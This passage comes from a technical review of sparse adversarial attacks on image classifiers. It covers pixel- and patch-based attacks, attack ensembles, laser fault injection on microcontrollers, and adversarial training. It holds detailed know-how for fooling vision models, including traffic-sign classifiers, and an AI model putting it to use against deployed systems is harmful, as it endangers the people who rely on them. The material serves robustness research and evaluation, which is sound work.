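| ImageNet, vision transformer | 211 | 459 | 0.021 |

Fainter changes required about eight times as many pixels on the two convolutional networks. The transformer's lower ratio probably understates the increase, because PGD0 needed only 170 pixels on the transformer without a limit on how much each pixel could change.

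### Counting groups instead of pixels

An attacker who changes pixels in groups first fixes the possible groups, such as all the rows of an image or all its 3 by 3 patches. Zhong and Liu define the group L0 norm as the smallest number of groups that together contain every changed pixel. When the groups are rows, changing one pixel counts as much as changing its whole row.

The smallest number of groups that cover the changed pixels, which is the norm, is difficult to find when groups overlap. The structured version of Sparse-PGD therefore limits the number of groups it selects, which is never below the norm but can exceed it. For example, if the attack selects three 3 by 3 patches, each one column to the right of the last, its count is three, but the norm is two because the first and third patches cover the whole area. In tests with fewer than five patches on CIFAR-10, the norm averaged more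 than 95% of the attack's count.

The attack stores its choice in a small array v, with one entry for every position where the shape fits inside the image. It stamps the shape at each chosen position, adds up the stamps, and replaces any value above 1 with 1. This is what happens with two 3 by 3 patches in a 5 by 5 image:

```
Positions v     Sum of stamps     Pixel mask m
1 0 0           1 1 1 0 0         1 1 1 0 0
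0 0 0           1 1 1 0 0         1 1 1 0 0
0 0 1           1 1 2 1 1         1 1 1 1 1
                0 0 1 1 1         0 0 1 1 1
                0 0 1 1 1         0 0 1 1 1
```

The patches share the centre pixel, so the mask has 17 pixels instead of 18. The stamp can also be a star, a heart or a letter, and a one-pixel stamp is the same as the ordinary attack. Sparse-PGD scores each position by adding up the gradients of all the mask pixels that a stamp would cover, much as it otherwise scores single pixels.

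Grouping the changed pixels only slightly weakened the attack on ordinary networks. Zhong and Liu combined structured Sparse-PGD with a structured Sparse-RS and attacked a CIFAR-10 network with 93.9% accuracy. Two 3 by 3 patches reduced its robust accuracy to 1.7%, and 15 scattered pixels reduced it to zero. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a network's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 4.0% with two 10 by 10 patches and to zero with 200 scattered pixels.

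Other attacks let the grouped region take any outline. StrAttack, an early example, encourages clusters with a sliding window, and the later GSE uses a different optimisation method for the same purpose. ATOS adds up a smooth penalty over overlapping windows:

Σ over windows b of [1 − exp(−‖δ_b‖₂² / 2σ²)],

where δ_b is the part of the perturbation inside window b and σ shrinks during the search. A window without changes adds 0, and one with a clear change adds nearly 1. With the 4 by 4 windows that ATOS uses on CIFAR-10, a pixel away from the border lies in 16 windows. Changing its neighbour as well brings in only 4 new windows, whereas a distant pixel would bring in another 16, so clusters are cheaper.

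Without a limit on brightness, grouped ATOS changed 666 pixels on ResNet-152, about seven times as many as its scattered version. GSE changed 558 but failed on 1.6% of the images. Across three networks and two kinds of target, grouped ATOS and GSE each changed fewer pixels in three of the six comparisons. ATOS touched fewer 8 by 8 windows than GSE on the two convolutional networks. Its window counts for the transformer are identical to its pixel counts. They are probably misprints, since even a compact block touches more windows than it has pixels unless it sits in a corner.

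### Adversarial watermarks

Zhong and Liu also combined a drawn shape with a cap on each change, and called the result an adversarial watermark. They tested a circle of 208 pixels and a letter "A" of 1,747 pixels on the ordinary ImageNet-100 network. The table shows robust accuracy under the combined attack.

| Largest change allowed | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.2% | 24.0% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
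| Letter "A" | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Tightening the cap on how much each pixel can change greatly weakened the circle but hardly affected the letter. The faintest letter changes 1,747 pixels by up to 8/255 each, and the strongest circle changes 208 pixels by up to 64/255 each. These limits allow almost the same total change, yet the letter left far fewer images correctly classified. This fits the finding by Shirian and colleagues that attacks on ordinary networks can spread a fixed total over many small changes. However, the letter covers about 3.5% of the image, so it is much less sparse than the circle. Even with a cap of 8/255, a watermark may still be visible, especially on a plain background.

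### Do grouped changes reveal what the model uses?

Zhu and colleagues compared grouped perturbations on six ImageNet photographs with class activation maps, which highlight the areas that contribute to a class's score. In five, the perturbation covered the most important parts of the object. The sixth showed a killer whale with its trainer, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to associate the two.

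Six photographs are weak evidence, particularly without a comparison with random patches. Objects are often near the middle of a photograph, where a random patch would overlap them too. Zhu and colleagues also found that their scattered perturbations did not always fall on the important areas, because some pixels outside the object had a stronger effect. The location of a perturbation therefore depends on the grouping rule as well as the network.

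Heshmati and colleagues measured the share of the perturbation's L2 norm that falls where a saliency map exceeds a threshold. This share was higher for ATOS than for StrAttack on every network they tested. But the saliency map and the attack both use the same network's gradients, so they are bound to agree somewhat. When perturbations on ordinary networks fell only partly on the object, they took this as a sign of how the networks perceive images. If changes both on and off the object count as support for that claim, the location of the changes cannot test it.

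New content can also change a prediction when placed in a region that did not support the original one. Adding a dog-like pattern to an empty sky might make a classifier predict "dog" even if the sky had no influence on the original prediction.

A better test would blur the attacked region in the original photograph and measure how far the correct class's probability falls. Researchers would compare that fall with the effect of blurring other regions of the same shape, equally far from the centre. They could also train a network on images with a planted cue, such as a coloured square that determines the label, and check whether the attack finds it.

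Heshmati and colleagues also report that, on two networks built to resist dense attacks, ATOS's changes looked more like features of the new class. They present the results as counterfactual explanations, images that show what would have to change for the network to predict a different class. They illustrate this with two photographs, which is too few to show how often the changes have a recognisable meaning.

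### From image files to physical devices

These attacks edit pixel values in a file. Zhong and Liu mention stickers on road signs as a physical counterpart, and they attacked a dataset of real traffic-sign photographs. Changing 600 of 50,176 pixels reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.9% to 0.3%. But they had first resized the photographs, some of which were only 15 by 15 pixels, to 224 by 224. In photographs that had been that small, the attack changed details finer than the camera had recorded, so a sticker on the sign could not reproduce the changes.

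An attacker can also tamper with the device that runs the classifier. Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) carried out two separate demonstrations in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*. In the first, which used only software, they used the one-pixel attack to select ten sensitive pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse, then tried flipping those pixels' bits. Nineteen of the 240 possible single-bit flips, assuming 24 bits per pixel, changed a ResNet's prediction. Flipping one bit also changed a prediction from deer to cat and another from truck to ship. They gave no success rate over a larger set of images.

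The second demonstration used a real laser on a 32-bit microcontroller whose casing had been opened from the back. The chip was running a short test program, not a neural network. While the program read a number from flash memory, the laser changed a chosen bit from 0 to 1. With a second beam, the setup could change two bits at once, but it could not change a 1 to a 0.

Dumont and colleagues propose aiming a laser at a few bits of the input image. They consider the input a better target than the last layers because a network's running time varies, which makes a late shot hard to time. On such chips, flash memory normally holds the network's weights, while SRAM holds intermediate results and probably the image too. Other researchers have used lasers to alter SRAM, so the idea is plausible. The attacker would still need to know the incoming image well enough to choose the right bits before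 the classifier processes it.

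## Measuring robustness when different attacks disagree

The strongest attack on one network can be among the weakest on another. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested sTRADES, a CIFAR-10 network trained on perturbations made by Sparse-PGD. With 20 pixels changed, the network still classified 84.0% of the images correctly under the projected version of Sparse-PGD and 80.5% under the unprojected version, but only 61.4% under Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients. The order reversed on XCiT, an ImageNet transformer trained to resist dense attacks. With 50 pixels changed, its accuracy was 30.5% under the better Sparse-PGD run and 40.3% under Sparse-RS. Testing with Sparse-PGD alone would have overstated the robustness of sTRADES by at least 19 percentage points, and testing with Sparse-RS alone would have overstated that of XCiT by at least 9.8.

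The ranking of attacks can change with the number of pixels allowed, even on the same network. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, Sparse-RS was stronger with 20 pixels, reducing accuracy to 20.0%, compared with 23.9% for the projected Sparse-PGD. With 100 pixels, Sparse-PGD reduced accuracy to 0.3% and Sparse-RS to 1.7%.

### Gradient masking when pixels change completely

The high scores of sTRADES under Sparse-PGD come from gradient masking, since its gradients lead the attack to the wrong pixels. The rank correlation between the predicted and the true benefit of adding a pixel was −0.17, so pixels with a higher predicted benefit tended to be slightly worse choices.

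A correct gradient can mislead a sparse attack. Suppose, for example, that brightening a black pixel by t changes the margin to 1 − 0.3t + 0.5t². The slope at t = 0 is −0.3. A dense attack limited to 8/255 changes the pixel by 0.031. A linear estimate from this slope gives a fall in the margin of 0.0094, and the actual fall is 0.0089. A sparse attack can turn the pixel fully white, so t = 1. The linear estimate is then a fall of 0.3, but the margin rises by 0.2.

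The error of 0.5 is the largest that the bound λC/2 allows, since the slope changes at a rate of λ = 1 and the pixel has C = 1 channel. A new pixel is guaranteed to lower the margin only if the fall predicted from the gradient is larger than λC/2. Nobody has measured λ for these networks, so the bound explains why predictions can fail but not how often they do.

Zhong and Liu instead attribute masking under L0 to the projection onto the non-convex pixel budget, which moves each update away from the gradient direction. This may contribute, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the negative correlation on sTRADES comes from adding single pixels without any projection.

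Masking can hide a complete lack of robustness. Zhong and Liu also tested a network trained on perturbations from PGD0. It kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD0 with 20 pixels but only 4.9% under Sparse-RS. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, describe an even clearer case, a network trained on a one-step version of Sparse-PGD. It classified 77.5% of unaltered images correctly and 90.4% of the images attacked in one step, so the attack had made them easier to classify. Stronger attacks reduced its accuracy to zero. By contrast, no attack has come close to breaking sTRADES completely, so it has some robustness, though its gradients make it look more robust than it is.

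### Sparse-AutoAttack

Zhong and Liu address the disagreement with Sparse-AutoAttack, which runs three attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. It follows the design of AutoAttack, a standard test for dense perturbations, and needs no tuning for each network. The unprojected Sparse-PGD runs first, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each. The attacks form a cascade, so each later attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

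Zhong and Liu left out AutoAttack's adaptive step sizes, momentum and special loss function because these brought no improvement under L0. They also left out targeted attacks, because a longer untargeted run did better for the same number of gradient computations.

The table shows robust accuracy in the tests for *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*.

| Network and pixel budget | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
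|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18, 5 | 8.7% | 18.6% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against L-infinity, 20 | 10.0% | 14.6% | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against L2, 20 | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES, 20 | 84.0% | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50, 50 | 3.7% | 21.9% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| ImageNet, XCiT, 50 | 30.5% | 33.3% | 40.3% | 28.4% |

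Each of the three attacks is the strongest on at least one network. On sTRADES, the two gradient attacks add almost nothing to Sparse-RS. On the other five networks, the three attacks combined are 1.1 to 2.1 points stronger than the best single attack, because they succeed on different images.

Attacks can differ in this way even when their scores agree. Zhong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a method that smooths the training loss. The two versions of Sparse-PGD left 67.2% and 67.7% of the images correctly classified and Sparse-RS left 65.4%, but Sparse-AutoAttack left 63.0%. Similar scores from several attacks therefore don't prove that any of them has found all the vulnerable images.

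The disadvantage is the amount of computation. If a backward pass, which computes the gradient, counts as two forward passes, then an image that survives every attack takes as much computation as 70,000 forward passes. The cascade saves little time on a robust network, where few images drop out early. On sTRADES, Zhong and Liu needed 148 minutes for 1,000 images, about as long as running the three attacks separately.

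### Proposing a change and accepting it

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats every sparse attack as a local search with two parts. The proposal generates the next candidate, which is a set of pixels to change and their new colours. The acceptance rule determines whether the search moves to that candidate. Researchers can therefore change one part of an attack and keep the other.

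| | Accepts every candidate | Accepts only if the loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient guides the proposal | Sparse-PGD | GRS |
| The proposal is random | blind search | Sparse-RS |

GRS, short for gradient-guided random search, is the paper's own attack.

The earlier estimate for blind swapping shows how much the acceptance rule helps. With 50 helpful pixels among 1,024, a search that keeps every improvement needs about 300 steps to get ten of them into its set of 20. A blind search accepts every swap, including those that remove helpful pixels, so it gets ten into a set only by chance.

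There are 184,756 ways to pick ten of the 20 changed pixels. The chance that all ten pixels in a given pick are helpful is at most (50/1,024)¹⁰, or 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Multiplying the two gives a chance of at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ per step, or about one success in 70 million steps, as stated earlier. This overestimates the chance, and an exact count gives about one in 250 million. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to choose pixels, but it would do no better than this if the gradient carried no information about which pixels help.

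### How far the gradient can be trusted

To find out what the gradient is useful for, the paper paused a search on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks and tried every possible single addition and removal. It also compared how often a gradient-guided proposal and a random one from Sparse-RS would lower the margin. Before step 1,000, the gradient-guided proposal lowered the margin 2.1 to 4.6 times as often as the random one on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against dense attacks. It lowered the margin less often than the random one on sTRADES and a similar network called sAT (0.8 and 0.9 times as often), and on three ImageNet convolutional networks trained against dense attacks (0.5 to 0.8 times as often).

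On CIFAR-10, Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS on the networks where predictions of how much the margin would rise if the attack removed a pixel were more reliable. The rank correlation between predicted and true rises was at least 0.36 on the five networks where Sparse-PGD won and at most 0.25 on the seven where it lost. This pattern does not hold on ImageNet, where the correlation was about 0.65 on two ResNet-50s but Sparse-RS was still the stronger attack with 50 pixels. The correlation may help explain why the attacks disagree, but it cannot replace running both.

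### How GRS works

GRS is close to Sparse-RS, except that the gradient influences which swaps it tries:

1. Choose k random pixels and give them random colours.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image. Score each unused pixel by the largest fall in the margin that the gradient predicts for any colour, and each changed pixel by how much it seems to contribute.
3. Draw some changed pixels to remove and the same number of unused pixels to add, favouring weak contributors for removal and high scores for addition.
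4. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the signs of the gradient suggest.
5. Query the network. Keep the new set if the margin is lower, and otherwise return to the old one.
6. Do not propose any of these pixels again until the attack has accepted a change.

The number of swapped pixels starts at 80% of the budget and shrinks on the same kind of schedule as in Sparse-RS.

In step 3, the probability of drawing a pixel is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average, and T is a temperature. A high temperature makes the draw nearly random, and a low one makes it follow the ranking closely. GRS uses T = 4 for additions and T = 1 for removals, since the ranking for removals is often more reliable. A pixel with a score two standard deviations above the average is therefore 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average pixel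 for additions, and 7.4 times as likely for removals.

On ImageNet, where a few pixels have very large scores, following the ranking for additions too closely weakens the attack. On three of the networks trained against dense attacks, a temperature of 2 would restrict the attack to about two of 50,126 unused pixels. In trial runs on two ResNet-50s, lowering the temperature for additions from 4 to 1 raised robust accuracy from 7.4% to 13.0% on one and from 7.8% to 11.0% on the other.

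Without step 6, GRS would also keep proposing the same few pixels, because the gradient stays the same until the attack accepts a change.

### GRS against the ensemble

The main comparison has 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. GRS was significantly stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack on eight, significantly weaker on one, and about equal on nine. The table shows six of the settings, with the number of images that only one of the two attacks broke. The evaluation used 2,000 images for each CIFAR-10 network listed and 1,000 for ImageNet.

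| Network and pixel budget | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | Broken only by GRS | Broken only by Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18, 5 | 5.7% | 6.0% | 14 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against L-infinity, 20 | 7.6% | 5.0% | 67 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against L2, 20 | 4.7% | 6.4% | 15 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES, 20 | 61.3% | 58.0% | 100 | 33 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50, 50 | 2.6% | 3.3% | 6 | 13 |
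| ImageNet, XCiT, 50 | 28.4% | 26.4% | 50 | 30 |

The significance test, McNemar's test, uses the last two columns. If two attacks were equally strong, an image that only one of them breaks would be equally likely to fall to either. A split of 100 to 33 would then be very unlikely, while a split of 14 to 20 could easily happen by chance.

GRS was clearly weaker than Sparse-AutoAttack on the ResNet-18 trained against L2 perturbations, where both versions of Sparse-PGD already did well. It was also weaker on the ordinary ResNet-50 when the budget rose to 100 pixels, where it left 0.9% of images correctly classified, against 0.3% for Sparse-AutoAttack. Across all the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS broke 455 images that Sparse-AutoAttack missed, and Sparse-AutoAttack broke 263 that GRS missed. GRS is a good single attack, but running both finds more errors than running either alone.

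GRS uses at most 30,000 forward passes per image, less than half of the ensemble's maximum. On three CIFAR-10 networks, it took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 527 to 699 seconds for the three members of Sparse-AutoAttack. That comparison ran every member on every image, which the actual cascade does not do, so GRS's speed advantage over the cascade is probably smaller.

### What happens without the acceptance rule

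To see which parts of GRS matter, the paper removed them one at a time. Accepting every candidate did by far the most damage.

| Network and pixel budget | GRS | GRS accepting every candidate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18, 5 | 6.0% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against L2, 20 | 6.4% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES, 20 | 58.0% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50, 50 | 3.3% | 27.3% |
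| ImageNet, XCiT, 50 | 26.4% | 43.7% |

The other parts had smaller effects. Allowing repeated proposals weakened the attack by 4.0 points on sTRADES and by 1.1 to 2.0 points on three ImageNet networks, but had almost no effect elsewhere. In an earlier version of GRS, using random colours weakened the attack by 0.9 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, and choosing pixels without the gradient weakened it by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

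This is strong evidence that GRS needs its acceptance rule, but weaker evidence that Sparse-PGD fails because it lacks one. Sparse-PGD also accepts every candidate, yet it did better than this version of GRS on all ten networks in the experiment, so its stored scores and colours must make up for much of the loss. Adding the acceptance rule to Sparse-PGD would test this explanation of its failures more directly.

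One unexplained result is that GRS left 3.4 percentage points fewer images correctly classified than Sparse-RS did on sTRADES, although every measurement of single changes suggested that the gradient was useless or harmful there.

### What AttackBench found for L0 attacks

*AttackBench* ranks attacks by how small their perturbations are, not by how many images they break at one budget. It gives each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes equally, and records the smallest successful perturbation. Taking the smallest one that any tested attack found for each image gives a reference curve of robust accuracy against the number of changes. An attack's score on a network is

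(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the accuracy without an attack, ε₀ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the reference curve up to ε₀. If accuracy is 0.9, ε₀ is 20 and the areas are 6 and 4.5, the score is 12/13.5, or 89%.

σ-zero, the minimum-norm attack by Cinà and colleagues, came first with an average score of 98.4% on five CIFAR-10 networks and 99.8% on four ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-10, FMN followed with 85.3%, a fast attack called VFGA with 80.2%, PGD0 with 66.7% and PDPGD with 39.3%. VFGA became much less reliable on ImageNet, where it found an error for only 63.6% of the images even with no limit on the number of changes.

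These scores are relative to the other attacks in the benchmark, which tested only six implementations of L0 attacks and omitted Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS. A score of 98.4% therefore does not mean that σ-zero comes within 2% of the true minimum. All six implementations also rely on gradients, so gradient masking could weaken them all and distort the reference curve. PGD0 was at a further disadvantage because, as a fixed-budget attack, it had to divide its 2,000 passes among ten runs at different budgets to find the smallest one that worked.

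At a fixed number of pixels, however, σ-zero and PGD0 were weaker than Sparse-AutoAttack, leaving 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images correctly classified on the nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against dense attacks. σ-zero is a reasonable first choice for finding the smallest perturbation for each image, but its first place in AttackBench does not make it the best test of accuracy at 20 pixels.

### What an evaluation should report

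Robust accuracy depends on which attacks are run and how much computation they use. For sTRADES at 20 pixels, robust accuracy was 84.0% under the projected Sparse-PGD, 61.3% under Sparse-AutoAttack and 58.0% under GRS. Combining GRS with Sparse-AutoAttack gave 56.3%, and running the earlier version of GRS for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 gave 55.3%. A paper should therefore name every attack, report their combined result for each image, and include at least one attack that uses only the loss to decide whether to accept a change. Sparse-RS is still the obvious choice when gradients are unavailable.

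A robustness evaluation should also give the number of forward and backward passes, because the ranking of attacks depends on them. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-PGD was far ahead of Sparse-RS on most networks in runs of fewer than 1,000 steps, while Sparse-RS was still improving after 10,000. Results at several pixel budgets are more informative than results at just one, and readers need to know whether the budget counts pixels or input entries.

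GRS's robust accuracy on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points across random seeds, so a single run cannot settle a half-point difference between attacks. Researchers should also tune an attack on different images from those in the final test. The GRS experiments did this, but they tuned on two of the five ImageNet networks they tested. The final settings improved the attack by 2.3 and 2.8 points on those two networks and by only 0.9 to 1.6 points on the other three, so the results on the first two may slightly overstate the attack's strength.

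Software errors can matter more than any of this. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-10 the L1 attack APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. AttackBench traced the gap to a default of five random restarts instead of one, which used up the passes too early. It also found that one library's L0 version of FMN crashed during the projection.

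Some simple checks catch many of these problems. The GRS experiments reran the network on every successful image to confirm that the image was misclassified, differed from the original in at most k pixels and had only valid colours. An attack with no pixel limit should succeed on every image, since it could replace the whole picture, so a lower success rate points to a fault in the attack or its settings. A rise in accuracy under attack, such as the one from 77.5% to 90.4% on the network trained with one-step perturbations, is evidence that the attack failed rather than that the network is robust.

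## Training classifiers to withstand sparse attacks

The main defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. For each small batch of training images, a program attacks the current network and then adjusts its weights so that it classifies the attacked images correctly. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that

minimise the average over all images of [max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ)],

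where L is the loss and the allowed perturbations change at most k pixels. The attack must be fast, because it runs on every batch, and it must be strong, because the network learns to resist only the perturbations it finds. A pixel budget makes it hard to meet both demands, since finding good pixels usually takes many steps.

### Training on PGD0 perturbations

Croce and Hein trained networks with PGD0 in 2019, and the first results looked promising. With ten pixels changed on CIFAR-10, their network had 46.0% robust accuracy against CornerSearch, compared with 2.2% for an ordinary network and 10.8% and 13.8% for networks trained against L-infinity and L2 perturbations. Training with PGD0 also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.4% to 82.3%. On MNIST with 15 pixels changed, the advantage over L2 training was small. The lowest accuracy under any of four attacks was 39.8% for the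 network trained with PGD0 and 34.0% for the one trained against L2 perturbations. CornerSearch fooled the L-infinity-trained network on every image.

Stronger attacks later removed most of the gain. Zhong and Liu trained two more CIFAR-10 networks with PGD0 and tested them with 20-pixel attacks. The networks looked robust under PGD0, but their accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack was only 2.4% and 4.5%. Networks trained only against L-infinity perturbations did slightly better, at 5.3% to 6.7%. PGD0 tends to keep the pixels it starts with, so the networks trained with it probably learned to resist changes only where PGD0 makes them.

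The better attack explains only part of the drop from 2019. At ten pixels, CornerSearch alone reduced the accuracy of Zhong and Liu's two networks to 20.7% and 22.1%, less than half of the earlier 46.0%. The networks and the attack's settings also differed from those in 2019.

### sAT and sTRADES

Zhong and Liu replaced PGD0 with 20 steps of their own attack, Sparse-PGD. They also tried training with 20 steps of Sparse-RS, which produced almost no robustness because random search rarely finds adversarial examples in so few steps.

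They used Sparse-PGD in two training methods. The simpler one, sAT, trains the network on the attacked images. The other, sTRADES, uses an existing loss called TRADES:

CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first term, the cross-entropy, penalises errors on the unaltered image. The second, weighted by β, penalises changes in the class probabilities caused by the attack.

Zhong and Liu made three changes to Sparse-PGD for training. They let it change more pixels than the later test allowed, chose between the projected and unprojected gradients at random for each batch, and lengthened the interval before it drew new random scores for the pixels. The table shows how each choice affected sTRADES under Sparse-AutoAttack with 20 pixels.

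| Choice | Options | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels allowed in training | 20 / 40 / 80 / 120 / 160 / 200 | 34.0 / 39.7 / 54.5 / 61.7 / 60.2 / 55.5% |
| Gradient | projected / unprojected / switch every 5 epochs / random | 41.5 / 39.4 / 51.5 / 61.7% |
| Unchanged steps before new scores | 3 / 10 / 20 | 51.7 / 61.7 / 60.0% |

The number of pixels the attack could change during training mattered most. A short attack limited to 20 pixels often picks the wrong ones, but one allowed 120 is more likely to include the damaging pixels. Switching randomly between the gradients may help because it keeps the network from adapting to the patterns of a single attack.

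The next table compares the resulting networks with others on CIFAR-10. Zhong and Liu trained separate sparse models for each pixel budget, and the accuracy without an attack is for the models tested at 20 pixels.

| Trained against | Accuracy without an attack | 10 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity (four networks) | 84.6–92.4% | 22.6–25.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
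| L2 (four networks) | 89.8–95.2% | 30.6–43.8% | 4.9–14.1% |
| L1 (two networks) | 76.2–80.7% | 43.2–45.9% | 16.8–16.9% |
| PGD0 (two networks) | 77.5–90.0% | 13.9–15.1% | 2.4–4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD, sAT | 84.5% | 57.4% | 36.2% |
| Sparse-PGD, sTRADES | 89.8% | 71.6% | 61.7% |

Among the networks trained without sparse attacks, those trained against L1 perturbations did best. Zhong and Liu suggest this is because L1 attacks produce fairly sparse changes. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the norm, since some of the L-infinity and L2 networks are larger and their training methods differ in other ways.

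sAT was less reliable than sTRADES. Its network for 15 pixels kept 37.6%, hardly more than the 36.2% of its network for 20 pixels, and was less accurate without an attack. Zhong and Liu describe its training as relatively unstable.

The methods also seemed to work on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, with attacks changing up to ten pixels, sTRADES kept 50.2% accuracy, while the best L1-trained network kept 18.5%. On ImageNet-100, with up to 200 pixels changed, sAT kept 61.2% and an ordinary network 0%. On traffic signs, with up to 600 pixels changed, sAT kept 85.4% and an ordinary network 0.3%.

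### Patches expose errors that scattered pixels missed

Zhong and Liu then attacked the same networks with rows and square patches. They also trained new networks on each shape. The table gives robust accuracy under the adapted Sparse-AutoAttack, except in the first line, which uses the strongest single attack.

| Attack | Most pixels changed | Ordinary network | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on this shape |
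|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one row | 32 | 1.0% | 54.6% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10, two 3 by 3 patches | 18 | 1.7% | 46.7% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one 5 by 5 patch | 25 | 1.7% | 26.7% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-100, one row | 224 | 5.2% | 65.8% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet-100, two 10 by 10 patches | 200 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet-100, one 14 by 14 patch | 196 | 1.7% | 14.6% | 39.6% |

The networks trained on scattered pixels are sTRADES on CIFAR-10 and sAT on ImageNet-100. Zhong and Liu interpret these networks' lower scores as a failure to withstand a type of perturbation they were not trained on.

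But the patch results also show that the robust accuracies measured with scattered-pixel attacks are too high. Two 3 by 3 patches change at most 18 pixels, and each pixel can take any colour, so every such attack is also a valid 20-pixel attack. The true robust accuracy of sTRADES at 20 pixels therefore cannot exceed 46.7%, yet its measured accuracy was 61.7% when Sparse-AutoAttack searched for scattered pixels and 58.0% under GRS, the stronger attack from 2026.

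The gap is much larger on ImageNet-100. sAT had kept 61.2% accuracy at a budget of 200 pixels, but two 10 by 10 patches, which fit exactly within that budget, reduced it to 10.0%. Most of its apparent robustness came from the earlier search failing to find perturbations that fool the model.

Patches are easier to search for than scattered pixels. A 3 by 3 patch has 900 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image, which gives about 400,000 pairs of positions, compared with about 5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 pixels. The size of the colour steps may also matter. The patch attacks changed each colour by 0.0125 per step, while the scattered attack used 0.25. When Zhong and Liu tried the larger step with a 5 by 5 patch on sTRADES, the projected Sparse-PGD left 58.1% of the images correctly classified, compared with 26.7% at the smaller step. They had tested several step sizes for scattered pixels and found little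 difference, but that test used an L1-trained network and no step below 0.0625.

Evaluations of networks trained against sparse attacks should therefore include patches that fit within the pixel budget. Adding these patches can lower the estimate of robust accuracy but not raise it, and on these two networks it lowered the estimate by 15 and 51 percentage points.

Training on the right shape helped considerably but did not solve the problem for large patches. The way the training attack was made larger than the test attack also mattered. For two 3 by 3 patches, training with more patches of the same size gave 72.3%, while training with bigger patches gave 67.9%.

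### What goes wrong with one attack step

Twenty attack steps per batch make training slow. On one graphics card, training took five and a half hours with sTRADES on CIFAR-10 and 325 hours with sAT on ImageNet-100. When Zhong and colleagues used a single step instead, robust accuracy at 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES and from 36.2% to zero for sAT.

The collapse of sAT is an example of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones. In training against dense attacks, this usually happens because the attack always takes a full-length step. The network learns to resist steps of that length, but a shorter step in the same direction still fools it.

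Zhong and colleagues tested whether this also happens under a pixel budget by keeping the pixels and direction of each one-step perturbation but reducing its strength. The network in the table had trained with a budget of 20 pixels.

| Strength of the perturbation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 69.8% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 88.0% | 90.4% |

Weaker perturbations caused some errors, but accuracy never fell below 69.1%, while Sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to zero. Zhong and colleagues also found that the two attacks changed very different pixels. They conclude that the one-step attack changes the wrong pixels, which would explain why several remedies from dense training did not solve the problem. These remedies adjust the strength or direction of a perturbation but do not improve the choice of pixels.

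The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. Reducing the strength moves all the colours back towards the original together, so it doesn't test new colours at the same pixels. A more direct test would keep the one-step attack's pixels and search thoroughly over their colours. If this search produced few errors, the problem would clearly be the pixels' locations.

Letting the attack change more pixels during training gives it a better chance of including damaging ones, but this did not make one-step sAT robust. With a training budget of 120 pixels, robust accuracy was still zero, and accuracy without an attack fell to 32.5%.

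### A rougher loss surface

Zhong and colleagues also argue that sparse training is unstable because small changes to the weights can abruptly change the loss or its gradient. Let g(θ) be the gradient of the attacked loss with respect to the weights. For two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂, with worst perturbations δ₁ and δ₂, they prove under smoothness assumptions that

‖g(θ₁) − g(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + C,

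where A, B and C depend on the network. The first term vanishes as the two sets of weights approach each other, but the others need not. A tiny update can make a completely different set of pixels the most damaging one, and the gradient can then jump.

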